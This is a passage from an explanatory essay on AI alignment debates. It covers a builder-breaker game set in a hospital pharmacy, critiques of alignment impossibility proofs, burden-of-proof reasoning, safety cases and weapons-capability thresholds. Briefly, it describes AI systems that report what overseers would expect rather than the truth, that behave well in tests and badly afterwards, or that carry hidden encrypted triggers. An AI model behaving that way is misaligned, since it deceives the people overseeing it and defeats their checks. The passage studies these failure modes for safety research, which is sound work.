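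The builder therefore uses only cases that the staff have checked carefully enough to get every answer right. The breaker replies that a system with a good understanding of the world already has a model of how people think, and can easily reuse it to predict the staff's answers. In training, predicting their answers earns exactly the same score as answering honestly. When a thief later fools the cameras in some new way, the system says the morphine is there, because that is what the staff would say.

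Suppose the builder then proposes a system with no model of people. The breaker answers that the system's picture of the world may be so complicated and so unlike ours that translating it into human terms is harder than learning from scratch what a person would say. Training might therefore still produce a predictor of human answers instead of a translator.

The breaker has now shown that three proposals might fail. The builder can learn from the stories what the next proposal has to deal with, which makes them more useful than a general warning that alignment is hard. They don't show that every method must fail, or even that these three proposals probably would.

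One objection is that the game is too strict. It rejects a method that fails in one plausible case out of ten as readily as one that fails in nine. Christiano says that his research concentrates on cases where almost everything goes wrong, and that much of humanity's chance of survival comes from easier cases. The game also doesn't measure how likely each failure is, which a hospital that had to choose a method tomorrow would want to know. The strictness makes more sense for research, where rejecting a proposal wastes only the time spent on it and nobody knows which case will turn out to be real.

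The other objection is that the breaker can describe only failures that somebody has imagined. If the breaker gives up, the method has survived a few people's ideas, which is some evidence for it but not a proof. People trusted several ciphers on the same kind of evidence. Both sides also have to agree on what counts as plausible, and a stubborn builder can dismiss any story as far-fetched.

### Has anyone proved alignment impossible?

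A proof that alignment is impossible would make the game pointless, and several published results sound like such a proof. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) collects results of this kind and marks which ones have been proved.

| What the result concerns | Status in the survey | What it rules out | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containing a superintelligence | Proved | Recognising, for every program, whether it will harm people | Running only programs that pass a cautious check |
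| Verifying software | Proved | One method that verifies every program | A proof about a particular program |
| Predicting a superhuman AI system | Proved, but not rigorously | Predicting its exact actions every time | Predictions that are good enough |
| Controlling AI | Proved, but not rigorously, and only "under degenerate conditions" | Perfect literal obedience to every order | Other kinds of control |
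| Preventing corrupted rewards | Proved | A solution that needs no simplifying assumptions | A solution with some assumptions and enough cross-checking |
| Explaining an AI system's decisions | Not proved | Explanations that are both fully accurate and understandable | Simpler, less accurate explanations |
| Switching an agent off | Not proved; open | Switching off some agents under certain conditions | Switching off others |

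The results on containment and verification are applications of Rice's theorem. Like most of the others in the table, they rule out something perfect or fully general.

The result about control is Yampolskiy's own. Suppose someone gives an AI system the order "Disobey!" If the system obeys, it has to disobey, and if it disobeys, it has done as it was told. Both cases are contradictory, so nobody can have perfect control over the system if that means it literally obeys every order. Brcic and Yampolskiy acknowledge that the same proof applies to people, and even to a person's control over themselves. A hospital doesn't lose control of its pharmacists because one of them can't obey "Disobey!", and it could build a robot that ignores contradictory orders. The survey leaves open whether people could control AI in looser ways, for example through a system that works out what they meant.

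Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that 100% guarantees of safety "cannot ever be obtained" but that probabilistic guarantees are attainable. The first claim needs qualifying, because a checker can prove that a dosing program never orders more than 50 milligrams. This is a complete guarantee about the program, but the patient could still receive more if a chip failed or a nurse misread the label. They make a similar point when they say that nobody knows the axioms of the physical world.

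Yao (2025) goes much further in *The Alignment Trap*, arguing that safe, highly capable AI faces five mathematical barriers, each enough by itself to make alignment impossible. One of his theorems is correct. It concerns checking whether a policy (a rule that gives an output for every input) is safe on all of its inputs.

For any formula built from m true-or-false variables, one can write software that takes values for the variables as input and acts safely if they make the formula true and dangerously if they make it false. The software is safe on all 2^m inputs exactly when the formula is always true. Deciding whether a formula is always true is coNP-complete. (In NP, "yes" answers have short justifications; in coNP, "no" answers do, and here the justification is a single dangerous input.) If P ≠ NP, no method can quickly check all software of this kind.

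This theorem again concerns a method that must handle every policy. Yao defends worst-case analysis by arguing that a capable AI system will search for the rare inputs that get around its safeguards. That is a good reason to demand safety on the worst input, but the theorem is about the worst policy. The 50-milligram checker quickly guarantees that the programs it approves are safe on every input, including any an enemy might choose.

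Yao also says that the barrier remains when people accept a small rate of error, and that society will demand a rate of at most one in a billion. However, for inputs of m bits, the proof applies only to tolerances below 1 in 2^m. At a tolerance of one in a billion, m can be at most 29, and a computer can test all 537 million inputs. With longer inputs, three billion random tests without a failure would give 95% confidence that the rate was below one in a billion. Random testing has serious problems, but the theorem doesn't establish them. The tests have to resemble real use, and, as Yao points out, an advanced system might behave well in tests and badly afterwards.

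Another of the barriers is the false claim that safe policies take up no volume in the space of possible neural networks, so training would never find one. For a counterexample, suppose a network multiplies an input between 0 and 1 by a single weight w to get a dose, and any dose up to 50 milligrams is safe. Every w from 0 to 45 keeps the dose at least 5 milligrams below the limit, so the safe weights cover a whole range of values. Yao's proof wrongly assumes that a tiny change to the weights can always make a safe network unsafe, even one well inside the limit. In his own simulation, 186 of 50,000 randomly chosen policies (0.372%) met the safety threshold without any training.

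The step meant to extend such results from perfect safety to small error rates also contains a mistake. Yao treats the policies with a larger permitted error as a subset of those with a smaller one, but the reverse is true, because every policy that errs at most 0.1% of the time also errs at most 1% of the time. The set of policies within the 0.1% limit could have no volume even if the set within the 1% limit has a large volume.

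Yao also states a theorem that for any list of alignment techniques, there is a policy that none of them can make safe. This is false as stated, because one technique is to replace every policy with a program that always answers "ask a pharmacist", which is safe. A useful technique would have to keep the system's abilities. Yao has a separate argument about that, but it relies on policies with a secret encrypted trigger for dangerous behaviour. Someone could build such a policy on purpose, but it doesn't follow that every capable system contains such a trigger.

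The five barriers rest on an argument Yao calls the Enumeration Paradox. Engineers use machine learning because they can't write down all the rules for a task. Yao argues that making the system safe takes examples that cover all the rules, and that engineers would need a complete list of the rules to produce those examples. The same reasoning would show that no machine can learn to recognise cats, which machines can do even though nobody can write down all the rules for that either. A learner may still generalise badly about safety, and rare disasters give it few examples to learn from, but showing this requires examining the learner and its data.

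### Who carries the burden of proof

With no proof either way, people argue about who has to prove what. Yampolskiy puts the burden on anyone who claims that people can control advanced AI. He correctly writes that the possibility of control "has not been formally established". But he also argues that advanced AI "can't be fully controlled", an impossibility claim that needs its own support. The lack of a proof that control is possible doesn't prove that it is impossible. His claim is also only about full control, and a hospital, for example, might be content with much less.

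Thorstad places the burden of proof on those who predict that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they exceed people by as much as people exceed mice. He thinks this extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that showing that such improvement is physically possible is not enough. Until the claim's supporters meet this "evidential burden", he recommends placing "very low credence" in it.

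He gives reasons for starting from doubt. Research tends to get harder as people use up the easy ideas. For example, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Progress also runs into bottlenecks. If only nine-tenths of a process can be sped up, the whole process can become at most ten times faster.

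Thorstad's burden is about what to believe. Disputes about safety methods are usually about what to do while the question is open, and for that purpose a burden of proof works as it does in a criminal court. If the prosecution doesn't prove its case, the jury acquits, even if most jurors think the defendant probably did it. The rule sets a default action without measuring how likely guilt is.

The default should depend on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose that waiting for a better safety method does 1 unit of harm, and that releasing the system now might do 200 units, which waiting would prevent. If the chance of that larger harm is p, the expected harm from release is 200p, so waiting is better when p is above 0.5%. Someone who is 98% sure that the system is safe should still wait, because a 2% chance of 200 units is an expected harm of 4 units, compared with 1 from waiting.

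This means Thorstad and Yampolskiy could both be right. Suppose "very low credence" means a 1% chance of explosive growth, and that such growth would bring a 50% chance of the harm. The chance of harm from explosive growth is then 0.5%, which is the break-even point even before counting any harm that AI could do without such growth.

One objection is that calculations like this can justify stopping anything. If the harm is 200 million instead of 200, waiting is better whenever the chance of harm is above one in 200 million, and nobody can show that a new AI system or a new vaccine is less likely than that to cause a disaster. Brcic and Yampolskiy notice this problem when they ask how much safety is enough, and they compare the question to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God.

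The objection is sound against calculations that use invented numbers. Waiting also has risks, and the calculation should include them. If the pharmacy system would prevent fatal mistakes, patients will die during the delay. If waiting has a one-in-200-million chance of causing an equally large disaster, say by letting a more reckless developer get ahead, the two chances cancel. It also helps to ask for a concrete account of how the harm would happen, as the breaker has to provide, before assigning it a number.

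The calculation doesn't justify waiting forever either, provided that people use the time to learn something. Suppose the chance that the system is dangerous is 2%, and the hospital spends the delay on a test that catches 80% of dangerous systems and never fails a safe one. If the system passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 0.004 ÷ 0.984, or about 0.4%, and a second delay like the first is no longer worth it. If the test caught only 10% of dangerous systems, a pass would leave the chance at about 1.8%, and the hospital should look for a better test.

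A developer can also be cautious without stopping, by adding safeguards. Suppose that stronger safeguards cost 0.1 and would prevent half of the harm. They are worth adding when 100p is more than 0.1, which means when p is above 0.1%. A risk too low to justify a delay can therefore still be a good reason to add safeguards.

### Safety cases and ruling out a capability

Some dangerous industries put the burden of proof on the developer. In Britain, operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms must write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. AI companies and government institutes have been adapting the idea.

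A safety case for the pharmacy system might start from the claim that it will not give any patient in this hospital a lethal overdose. That claim would rest on narrower ones: that the software can't order more than 50 milligrams of certain drugs, that the monitor catches dangerous combinations, and that a pharmacist can stop the system within a minute. Each needs its own evidence, such as a proof for the dose limit and trials for the monitor. The format makes it easier for a critic to find the weakest claim, but it doesn't make that claim any stronger, and a developer who wants to release a product may not look very hard for weaknesses.

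For the most serious harms, developers have often relied on the simpler argument that the model isn't capable of causing them. One success would refute this impossibility claim, but a failure shows only that the model failed with those prompts and tools. If a model fails all 300 independent attempts at a task, the testers can be 95% confident that its success rate is below 1%, but only for attempts of that kind, and someone with better prompts might succeed more often. Yao also proves that for any fixed set of tests, some policy passes all of them and does something catastrophic on another input.

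Anthropic's rules required stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that its new model, Claude Opus 4, could do this, but it could no longer clearly rule it out, as it had done for earlier models. In May 2025, it therefore released the model with the stronger safeguards, which included better protection against theft of the model and filters against requests for help with such weapons.

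This is a default action in the sense of the cost calculation. Anthropic didn't have to believe that the model was dangerous, and the decision was not a mistake just because the model might turn out not to be. The safeguards were much less burdensome than withholding the model, so a fairly small chance of harm was enough to justify them. However, the company wrote the rule, ran the tests and judged the results itself, and a court would not let one party do all of that.

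By 2026 the question had moved to a higher threshold. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated that model as having reached the threshold for non-novel chemical or biological weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the next threshold, for novel ones. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance.

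A step change is harder to catch than gradual progress. If models improve gradually, a developer can set the threshold below the dangerous level, and a model will cross it before becoming able to do real harm. A model that improved suddenly could go from well below the threshold to well above the dangerous level between two rounds of tests. Testing more often during training would help. So would preparing stronger safeguards in advance, because a developer who starts work on them only after a model crosses the threshold won't have them ready when they are needed.
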